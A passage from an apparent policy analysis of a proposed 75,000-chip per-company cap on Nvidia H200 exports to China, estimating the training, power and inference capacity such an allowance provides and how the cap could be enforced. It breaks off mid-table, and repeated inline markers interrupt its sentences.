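Officials would count AMD's chips toward the cap so that a company could not buy 75,000 H200s and then another 75,000 chips of similar capability from AMD. A buyer that took 25,000 MI325Xs, for example, could take only 50,000 H200s. But the cap would apply to the number of chips, and the MI325X has nearly a third more total processing performance (TPP) than the H200, so 75,000 MI325Xs would equal about 99,000 H200s in TPP. AMD's separate allowance was probably too small for a sale of that size.

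Nvidia's shares fell by almost 1% in late trading. The small drop is unsurprising because the company had just told investors to expect no such sales in China.

### Why officials wanted to limit each buyer

The administration had publicly defended the sales partly by citing a limit on quantity. "We're not opening the floodgates," Kratsios told the House subcommittee, pointing to the rule that exports to China could not exceed half of American sales. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, raised the possibility that China would use the chips to design nuclear weapons or plan military logistics. Kratsios replied that "the Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). If so, refusing China the H200 would not stop such work, and the sales would matter for how much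 computing power they added.

Hawkins and King reported that some officials regarded volume as the most important constraint. Those most worried about national security had won an overall limit of one million H200s, far below what Nvidia had proposed but above what many officials wanted. They were still concerned that a million chips, clustered together, would let China build one of the world's largest supercomputers.

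A national ceiling does not prevent one company from buying most of the chips and connecting them in one cluster or a few nearby data centres. If 13 companies had 75,000 each, China would have almost as many chips in total, but each company could build only a much smaller cluster with its own chips. Bloomberg estimated that 75,000 chips would fill a mid-size data centre of roughly 100 megawatts.

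The supercomputer concern is a reason to limit each buyer, but it does not explain the choice of 75,000. A limit of 50,000 or 100,000 would also have kept any one company from buying a million chips. Hawkins and King call the concern "one reason" for the discussions and do not report how officials chose the number.

The 75,000-chip cap was not in the rule, so officials could raise or drop it without changing a regulation. That flexibility was useful while Trump was preparing to meet Xi. He hoped to agree on H200 exports to "nonmilitary" Chinese companies, according to people familiar with the preparations. But Washington had designated, or planned to designate, three of China's four biggest technology companies as Chinese military companies, a label they reject. A strict reading of "nonmilitary" would have excluded most of the largest buyers and made the cap matter much less.

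### Nvidia's complaints about the conditions

Hawkins and King reported that before the proposed cap became public, Nvidia had accused officials of undermining Trump's plan and had sometimes complained that the conditions were onerous enough to deter Chinese companies from buying any H200s.

One of those conditions, protecting supplies for American customers, had the same aim as the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had opposed in 2025. Another required Chinese buyers to carry out "rigorous" checks to keep the chips from benefiting the military, a concern Nvidia has dismissed. Nvidia was resisting these "Know Your Customer" requirements in February, according to a Reuters report cited in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026).

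Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not offer to relax the detailed terms of Nvidia's licences. He told a congressional hearing that month that the company "must live with and must hew to" them. Asked whether he trusted China to do the same, he said he would leave that opinion to the president. On the All-In Podcast in January, he had been similarly noncommittal about the case for the sales, which he attributed to Jensen Huang. He said plenty of people disagreed with Huang, but "this is the president's deal".

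Nvidia's complaint is plausible, at least for cloud companies. A buyer that rents out computing power has to disclose its intended Chinese cloud customers to a foreign government and accept limits on where the models those customers train can go. The ban on overseas use also removed the purpose of most of the original requests. Hawkins and King asked Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance whether they would apply for more chips to use in China instead, and none answered.

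But Nvidia had a commercial interest in looser terms, and the public evidence does not show how many buyers the conditions put off. Chinese companies also had to consider their own government's wishes, so a missing order could have more than one cause. On 17 March Huang said that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting H200 production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). He said the outlook had changed in the previous couple of weeks. Nvidia still had no revenue from these sales, as Eastland and King reported in *Nvidia CEO says company firing up H200 production for China*, but it probably would not have restarted production if it thought the terms had driven its customers away.

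The cap would reduce sales only to companies that accepted the other conditions and wanted more than 75,000 chips. If those conditions deterred buyers as much as Nvidia maintained, few companies would have ordered that many, and the cap would have little effect.

### Which limit would take effect first

China's four biggest technology companies, each buying the maximum, would together receive 300,000 chips:

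4 × 75,000 = 300,000

This is less than a third of the national ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would take more than 13 such buyers:

1,000,000 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 13.3

Thirteen companies buying 75,000 chips each would receive 975,000, leaving 25,000 of a million for a fourteenth. The January rule's limit, half of American sales, might be somewhat less than a million. The Center for a New American Security estimates it at 850,000 H200s, which the twelfth company's purchases would reach.

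Few Chinese companies can afford 75,000 H200s, which would cost about $2.2 billion at the price implied by earlier estimates of the government's fee. If the four largest companies each bought the maximum and every other buyer took 10,000, it would take 70 smaller buyers to bring the total to the national ceiling of one million. If demand is as concentrated as Bloomberg described, the cap on each company would limit sales long before the national ceiling did.

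Without the proposed per-company cap, the national ceiling would have limited China's purchases if the reported orders for two million chips were real. Alibaba and ByteDance alone wanted at least 400,000 chips, more than the four largest companies together could have bought under the cap. The cap would have cut their purchases by at least 250,000 chips. Smaller companies could have bought some of these, so China's total would not necessarily have fallen by the same amount.

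The cap could also have cost Nvidia and the US government billions of dollars. At about $28,900 per chip, sales of 300,000 chips would be worth about $8.7 billion, compared with $28.9 billion for a million. The government's 25% share would fall from about $7.2 billion to $2.2 billion.

Selling fewer H200s to China would have made it easier to protect supplies for American customers. Nvidia could have filled orders for 300,000 chips from its reported stock of 700,000, whereas a million would have required at least 300,000 new ones. According to the Institute for Progress, the company had redirected manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin. In March Huang said Nvidia would fall "short" of demand for Blackwells and Rubins, which made any new H200 production for China harder to reconcile with the supply condition. His decision to restart H200 production suggests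 that Nvidia expected to sell to more than four capped customers or no longer had all of the earlier stock.

### What the report left open

Bloomberg did not say what period the 75,000-chip cap covered. It could have applied to each year, to the life of a licence or to all purchases while the policy lasted, so the report gives no basis for calling it an annual limit. The existing rules do not settle the period either. Licences normally last four years, while the January rule compares exports to China with all American shipments since a chip's launch.

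The period the cap covers could also change which limit takes effect first. Under a permanent cap, the four largest companies could never receive more than 300,000 chips in total. If the cap reset each year but the one-million ceiling did not, the same companies could buy 900,000 chips in three years and reach the ceiling in the fourth.

It was also unclear whether a parent company and its subsidiaries would share one allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks at a buyer's ultimate parent to decide whether a company outside China counts as Chinese. But the January rule has no instructions for adding up purchases within a corporate group in China. If each subsidiary had its own allowance, a group could buy 225,000 chips through three subsidiaries, more than the minimum of 200,000 that Alibaba and ByteDance each reportedly wanted.

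PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco* attributed to Bloomberg the claim that large companies would probably apply "under multiple customers" and could still end up with most of the chips. Bloomberg reported nearly the opposite, that the cap would limit the few giants behind most applications to hundreds of thousands of chips in total. PC Gamer also wrote that 75,000 was half of what Alibaba and ByteDance wanted, but Bloomberg had reported less than half. Da Costa's *US Weighs 75K Cap Per Chinese Customer on Nvidia H200 Chips* attributed the proposal to the Biden administration, which had left office more than a year earlier.

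Renting raises a similar difficulty, because the January rule lets Chinese cloud companies rent out their H200s. Bloomberg did not report whether rented chips would count towards the customer's limit, the owner's or both. If they counted only towards the owner's, a company that had bought its 75,000 could rent another 75,000 from a cloud provider. BIS could write stricter terms into individual licences, but it would have to rely on the Chinese providers to report who was using their chips. A limit on H200 purchases also would not stop Chinese companies from continuing to rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

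## How much computing power 75,000 H200 chips provide

How strict the 75,000-chip limit is depends on what one company could do with that many chips. The company would use them both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, while running models depends more on memory, so the two uses need separate calculations.

### Training a model

An H200 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. The combined peak speed of 75,000 is therefore:

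989 × 10^12 × 75,000 ≈ 7.4 × 10^19 operations per second

No training run sustains that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H200 can send data to the other seven chips on its board at 450 gigabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis. (Lenovo's figure of 900 counts both directions.) The network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. Data moves at one-ninth the speed once it leaves the board, and a large model has to spread over many boards.

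Developers call the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic "utilisation". Meta reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3.1 405B model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. That makes 40% a reasonable assumption, though it would be harder to reach with nearly five times as many chips. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

7.4 × 10^19 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

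This assumes that the company puts all 75,000 chips in one cluster, uses them for a single model and has no long outages. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumptions | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| The same at 30% utilisation | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| The same at 50% utilisation | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| The same for 180 days | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| The same with 50,000 chips, leaving 25,000 for other work | 1.5 × 10^26 |
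| 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation, 90 days | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation, 180 days | 9.2 × 10^26 |

Developers rarely get the full benefit of the H200's doubled speed on 8-bit numbers, because they keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision and the links between boards don't get any faster. So the 30% row is probably the more realistic of the two 90-day results for 8-bit training.

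The least realistic assumption is that all the chips work on one model. Developers also need computing power for experiments, failed attempts and smaller test models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, found that final training runs used less than half of the computing power for research even at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. If a company used a third of its chips' time for final runs, those runs would total about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, not much more than a single 90-day run on the full cluster.

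### Comparison with existing models

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 75,000 H200s would take about 195 days to match that. A company that trained efficiently at 8-bit precision could finish in just over three months.

Larger training runs than Grok 4's have probably taken place since xAI released it in July 2025, though developers rarely publish how much computing they use. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4, the largest runs of December 2026 would each need around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 75,000 H200s more than five years.

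That projection is uncertain, but American developers have the hardware for runs of roughly this size. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis data centre of that name has the computing power of 1.11 million H100s. Under the same assumptions as for the H200s, the data centre could deliver 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, although its owner, SpaceXAI, shares it with Anthropic and Cursor.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. 75,000 H200s would supply that many chip-hours in 37 hours. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology, multiplies the disclosed figure by 1.5 because Chinese developers have reasons to understate their computing. With that adjustment, a 90-day run on 75,000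 H200s would still provide 39 times as many chip-hours as V3 used.

V3 is now two years old, and more is known about the chips used to train newer Chinese models than about the total computing power used. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026, entirely on Huawei chips. Within a week of its release, the model led the rankings for models with published weights, according to Tom's Hardware.

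If those accounts are right, a Chinese company can train a strong model with less computing power than 75,000 H200s provide. With all 75,000, it could go well beyond V3 and, in about half a year, match Grok 4's scale, but it could not keep up with the largest American training runs.

### Electricity

At their full rating of 700 watts each, 75,000 H200s draw:

75,000 × 700 watts = 52.5 megawatts

The rest of the site uses about as much power as the chips themselves. SemiAnalysis puts the total at 1.37 kilowatts per chip once the ordinary processors, network cards and cooling are included, which comes to 103 megawatts for 75,000 chips. Hawkins and King reported a similar figure, roughly 100 megawatts, and compared it with the sites OpenAI was planning, which would each use at least one gigawatt, or ten times as much.

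By November 2026, one data center had more than a gigawatt of IT power, which excludes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. Epoch AI estimates that total site power is 20% to 50% higher than IT power. A site with 103 megawatts of total power therefore has 69 to 86 megawatts of IT power, and New Carlisle has 12 to 15 times as much.

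Electrical power is a poor guide to computing power when sites use different chips. Epoch AI also measures sites in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses 16-bit speeds. The H200 does arithmetic exactly as fast as the H100, so the figures are also H200 equivalents. A cluster of 75,000 H200s would have had almost as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100 equivalents. The record has since doubled about every seven months.

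Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with nearly the same computing power as 75,000 H200s but twice the IT power. Two other Chinese sites, which the institute covers in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, also get much less arithmetic from each megawatt:

| Site | Chips | H200 equivalents | IT power (megawatts) | H200 equivalents per megawatt |
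|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site at the cap | H200 | 75,000 | about 80 | about 940 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 | 560 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 | 190 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,180 |

Together, 75,000 H200s would perform about 7% as many calculations per second as Colossus 2. Ascend chips need about twice as much power as H200s to do the same work, which would matter to a Chinese buyer mainly where electricity or grid connections were scarce.

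### Running finished models

A model handles each request in two stages. In "prefill" it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. In "decode" it writes the answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time, and memory bandwidth often limits the speed. Memory capacity determines how many copies of a model a company can run.

Together, 75,000 H200s have 10.6 petabytes of memory (10.6 million gigabytes) and can read it at 360,000 terabytes per second. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a board of eight chips, but only 128 gigabytes remain for the model's working record of its current conversations. Long documents or many simultaneous users would quickly fill that space. Spreading the model across two boards leaves 1,256 gigabytes, nearly ten times as much. The 75,000 chips could hold about 9,400 copies of the model on one board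 each, or 4,700 on two.

One board can read 38.4 terabytes per second. If every step required reading all the model's parameters, the board could complete at most 38 steps per second. Each step can add a token to many users' answers at once, so the board's total output is far higher than 38 tokens per second. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the amount of data the board has to read.

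Estimating the number of tokens a day is much harder. ChinaTalk assumes about 0.8 million tokens per hour from each H100 equivalent when it estimates business use, and that chips for running models are busy 55% of the time. Applied to the cap, this gives:

75,000 × 0.55 × 0.8 million × 24 ≈ 0.8 trillion tokens a day

ByteDance alone was processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. At ChinaTalk's per-chip rate, ByteDance would have needed about 2.8 million H200s, as many as ChinaTalk estimates for the whole country, so the rate must be far too low for ByteDance's traffic.

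ChinaTalk's own figures for casual users imply a much higher rate. It assigns about 1,000 H100 equivalents to some 300 million people who each use 1,000 tokens a day, which works out to 12.5 million tokens per chip-hour. At that rate, 75,000 H200s could process about 12 trillion tokens a day. Small models answering short questions need much less computation per token than large models reading long documents, so both rates could be right for different services.

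In October 2025, 75,000 H200s could have handled between 3% and 41% of ByteDance's load. The share would be smaller now, since ChinaTalk estimates that global token use grows about fivefold a year. Even at 41%, a company of ByteDance's size probably could not rely on these chips alone.

The H200 is also further behind newer chips at running models than at training them. Based on figures Reuters gave in December 2025, 75,000 H200s would match about 50,000 Blackwells in training models but only 15,000 in running them. The gap matters most for AI agents, which work through long tasks and keep a lot of text in memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

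### Why conversion by TPP can mislead

H200 equivalents allow comparisons between different chips, but like total processing performance (TPP), they measure only arithmetic speed. This matters most for the H20, because an H200 has nearly seven times its TPP but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth (4.8 terabytes per second, compared with about 4).

Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre has about 213,000 H20s, according to Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data. Together they equal 32,000 H200s in arithmetic speed and about 178,000 in memory bandwidth. Compared with Zhangbei, 75,000 H200s would have more than twice the capacity for training but could have less than half the capacity for writing answers to users.

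Huawei's chips, by contrast, tend to be less useful than their TPP suggests. The Ascend 950PR does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200 but has a third of its memory bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes per second. Epoch AI also considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so developers achieve a smaller share of the chips' peak speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix system partly makes up for this with fast links among all 384 of its chips, while an H200 has such links only to the other seven on its board.

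Unlike the H200, the Ascend 950 can work with 4-bit numbers, so comparing the two chips at 8 bits overstates the H200's relative speed for models that run well at 4 bits.

### Huawei's output

US officials expected a few million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. At the conversion rate implied by ChinaTalk's figures, those would equal at least 1.5 million H200s in computing power. The Institute for Progress's calculation implied only about 250,000 H200s for all of China.

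Epoch AI's estimate, updated in September 2026, falls between them. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice its estimate of 800,000 for 2025. It got this figure by working out how much memory Huawei could obtain. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
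|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans that Epoch AI cites. These chips can do as much arithmetic as 880,000 H200s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output will equal 23 million H200s, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure rises to only 6%.

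Epoch AI's estimate is the most recent and most detailed of the three. But about a third of the chips in it depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory "highly speculative". If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

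One company's 75,000 H200s would provide about as much computing power as a month of Huawei's chip production. The company would need nearly 150,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to match them.

### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have the use of about 2.8 million H200 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The total does not include any H200s sold under the new policy. The table sets its four parts beside other estimates and shows how large one company's allowance would be in comparison:

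| Source of computing power | Central estimate | Range | 75,000 H200s as a share of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 8% |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 17% |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 11% |
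| Chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 7% |
| Chips rented from US-made stock (King) | about 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million | 11% |
| Total (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 3% |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. It includes nearly 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H200s. Company reports also support much of ChinaTalk's total for Chinese-made chips. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of that total, and the rest comes from nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head.

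Estimates of smuggling are far less certain. ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 first gave a median of 240,000 H100 equivalents. The median rose 30%, to 312,000, because of one criminal case, in which executives at Supermicro, a server maker, allegedly conspired to divert Nvidia chips worth $2.6 billion to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the higher figure in the table. It also reports a mismatch in trade data for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 110,000 H200s at $28,900 each, or fewer if the price included complete servers or a smuggler's premium.

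Smuggled chips may also be harder to use together. Nvidia will not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them, so 75,000 licensed H200s might be more useful to a company than the same number of smuggled ones.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (Cassia King, 2026) estimates between 670,000 and about 9 million H100 equivalents, and King considers the true number likely to be close to the lower bound, which comes from press reports of actual rentals. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips that were not available to rent or that American AI developers were using. Both her estimate and ChinaTalk's predate the November 2026 US rule on remote access.

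ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips in other countries for large-scale training, because data takes too long to travel. The delay would be a problem for a training run split between China and Malaysia, but it should not matter much if all the chips are in one Malaysian data centre, since they mostly exchange data with one another. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle, which seems more plausible.

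A large company could also afford to rent the chips. At SemiAnalysis's rates of $1.22 to $2.05 per chip-hour, 75,000 H200s would cost about $200 million to $330 million for 90 days, compared with about $2.2 billion to buy them.

One check on the national total is a separate ChinaTalk estimate of the computing that Chinese chatbots, businesses, surveillance systems and training runs would need, which also came to 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the estimate assumes that 20% of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment. The result would be 1.9 million at 30% or 5.6 million at 10%.

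The other check uses official Chinese figures. Trivium China (2026) reported that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI computing power (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations per second), about 17% of the national total, which implies about 1,630 exaflops nationwide. Trivium China compares Inner Mongolia's capacity to that of Colossus 1, another Memphis data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at 280,000 H100 equivalents. The two capacities match if the official figure counts 16-bit operations. China would then have about 1.65 million H200 equivalents on its own territory, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures give without rented chips.

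### What the cap would mean for one company

Public estimates cover individual data centres better than whole companies. For Alibaba, the clearest comparison is its Zhangbei data centre, where adding 75,000 H200s would more than triple the arithmetic capacity. Alibaba also has other chips, including those from T-Head. Even the Zhangbei figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI earlier estimated the site's capacity at about 130,000 H100 equivalents, four times its current estimate.

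ByteDance may own and use the chips at VNET's Ulanqab site, which together have the computing power of 123,000 H200s. If so, buying the full 75,000 H200s would add about 60% to that. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 388,000 H200s by the third quarter of 2027, so the purchase would soon matter much less if Huawei could supply the chips for the expansion. ByteDance also rents a lot of computing power in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk calls its cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, the biggest variable in the whole rental estimate.

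Tencent is harder to assess because ChinaTalk includes its overseas projects in the rental total but does not list them separately. Outlook Business reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run models. Those chips would match about 81,000 H200s in arithmetic speed, slightly more than the cap. They would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so few other companies could install as many that year.

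Buying 75,000 H200s would be a large addition for any of these companies but a small total by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 23 times as many, and that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million.

Two Chinese companies later got approval for 150,000 chips each, through separate Nvidia and AMD licences. With 150,000 H200s, every result above would simply double. But the AMD half consists of MI325Xs, which have nearly a third more TPP than H200s, more memory and a power rating of 1,000 watts:

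| | 75,000 H200s | 150,000 H200s | 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 equivalents | 75,000 | 150,000 | about 174,000 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 7.4 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| Power for the chips (megawatts) | 52.5 | 105 | 127.5 |
| Power for the whole site (megawatts) | about 100 | about 205 | about 250 |
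| Memory (petabytes) | 10.6 | 21.2 | 29.8 |

In 90 days, the mixed purchase would provide slightly more computing than Grok 4's training used. Nvidia's and AMD's chips use different software and links, so a company would probably keep them in two clusters. It could train a model on one and serve customers from the other. That would still give it a considerable advantage over a company with 75,000 chips for both jobs.

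### What the cap would mean for China

If only China's four largest technology companies each bought the maximum, the country would gain 300,000 H200s. That would add about 11% to ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies can use, or 17% if the estimate excludes rented chips. It would equal about a third of Huawei's 2026 output.

Those percentages understate the effect on training. ChinaTalk argues that China's training clusters need the country's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, so China could have plenty of computing power for running models but too little for training them. It estimates that all Chinese training takes the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s running for roughly four months a year. One company's 75,000 H200s would equal almost 60% of that, and 300,000 would be more than twice as much. GLM-5.2 is evidence that Huawei's chips can also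 train competitive models, which makes the H200s less essential than ChinaTalk implies. The H200s would still be faster and easier to program than Huawei's chips.

If 13 or 14 companies together bought the national maximum of one million H200s, China would gain more computing power than Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three times as many H200s would exceed China's own production until 2028 or 2029. No single buyer's H200s would provide more than 7% of Colossus 2's computing power.

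## The case for and against limiting each company

Some officials feared that China would link all its H200s into one supercomputer. The 75,000-chip cap would prevent this only if the strongest models need very many chips under one owner, if Chinese companies would not or could not pool their allowances, and if the US government can enforce the limit. No official appears to have made this argument in public, and some parts are much stronger than others.

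### Why one large owner could matter

A company with a million H200s could do roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP of training in 90 days, about 13 times as much as a company with 75,000, if both kept their chips equally busy. Thirteen companies with 75,000 each could do nearly the same amount of computation, but they would train 13 separate models. Combining those models afterwards would not produce the model that a single large run would.

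IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 as it stood in March 2026. Under the cap, DeepSeek could buy about 27% of that number.

A developer does not need the largest training run to build a strong model. Chinese companies reportedly trained competitive models on Huawei chips with less computing power than 75,000 H200s provide. Developers also use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scored results. Much of that computing goes to generating the attempts, which separate groups of chips can do without fast links between them. The cap would therefore hamper a company trying to match the largest American training runs more than it would hamper one willing to stay slightly behind.

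Running finished models doesn't require a large cluster. A copy of a trillion-parameter model fits on one or two boards of eight chips, so ten companies with 7,500 H200s each could serve about as many users as one company with 75,000. IAPS estimated that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. At the same rate, 75,000 would serve about 600 million. If the main danger comes from what China does with finished models, the country's total number of H200s matters much more than how they are divided among companies.

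### Training across several sites

A company can also train one model across several data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, this way, using its own network, which was fast enough to keep the chips synchronised.

In the simplest version of this method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange their corrections and average them. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange involves 2,000 gigabytes, or 16,000 gigabits:

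16,000 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 40 seconds

If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange data after every step, with a 40-second delay each time, the chips could spend most of their time waiting. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which lets each site take about 500 steps between exchanges. The delay would then follow 5,000 seconds of work and take up less than 1% of the time. In their experiments on small language models, eight groups of chips using this method did as well as groups that exchanged data at every step.

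Results with small models may not carry over to the largest ones. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a ten-billion-parameter model on chips on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of what 75,000 H200s could do in 90 days. Still, given Google's experience with Gemini, distance alone probably would not keep Chinese companies from combining their chips. A group of data centres in Inner Mongolia with good fibre links would face a much easier problem than Prime Intellect did.

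### Whether companies would pool their chips

The stronger obstacle to a joint training run is commercial. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are competitors, and they would have to agree on whose engineers would run the training, whose data to use and who could sell the model. Each would also have to give up scarce chips that it needs for its own customers.

Renting chips avoids most of these problems. A developer that rents from three cloud companies pays them a fee and keeps the model for itself. The January rule allows such rentals, so a developer can pool chips through ordinary cloud contracts, without unusual cooperation between rivals.

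The Chinese government could also push companies to cooperate. In December 2025 regulators gathered Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed, and Beijing had earlier barred technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light*. With that much influence over purchases, the government could probably get companies to lend chips to a national project, but it would have to decide that one larger model was worth more than the services those companies already provide.

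### Enforcing the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security can easily count chips when it issues licences. It expected the January rule to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, few enough for one official to keep a running total for each buyer. Finding out who controls the chips after delivery is harder, and the bureau was short of people to do it. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said the loss of career technical experts had "significantly undermined" its ability to administer the controls, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*. She and a Republican colleague proposed letting the Commerce Department appoint 25 more experts.

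A corporate group could multiply its allowance by buying through subsidiaries unless BIS counted all purchases under the same ultimate parent together. The January rule already applies an ultimate-parent test to Chinese companies abroad and to remote users. But many Chinese technology groups control affiliates through contracts instead of shares, so BIS would have to look at who runs a company as well as who owns it. Front companies that hide the real buyer would get past both tests.

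The obvious way to stop companies from exceeding the limit through cloud providers is to count the chips they rent towards it. A company that had bought 50,000 H200s could then rent only 25,000. Exporters already submit customer lists that give BIS some of the information it would need. But the lists don't have to show how many chips each customer will use, and customers change while a licence is in force. BIS would need regular usage reports from Chinese cloud companies, which would lose business by reporting honestly.

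The plan to count AMD's chips towards the same 75,000 would have dealt with purchases from two manufacturers, but BIS later let two companies get twice that number by buying from both. A limit in total processing performance (TPP) would also take account of the MI325X's higher speed:

75,000 × 15,800 ≈ 1.2 billion TPP

That would allow 75,000 H200s or about 57,000 MI325Xs, although it would still ignore AMD's larger memory.

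Finally, a per-company cap does not limit China's total. Each new buyer can add 75,000 chips, so 20 buyers could have 1.5 million. The reported plan therefore also kept the national ceiling. That ceiling can still rise, because every two H200s Nvidia sells in the United States allow it to sell one more to China.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The quotas in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule addressed a similar problem, though they did not apply to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that one aim was to reduce the risks from the unchecked spread of the most advanced models and "largest clusters".

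The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the main allowances for buyers outside 18 close allies:

| Buyer | Allowance, in advanced chips |
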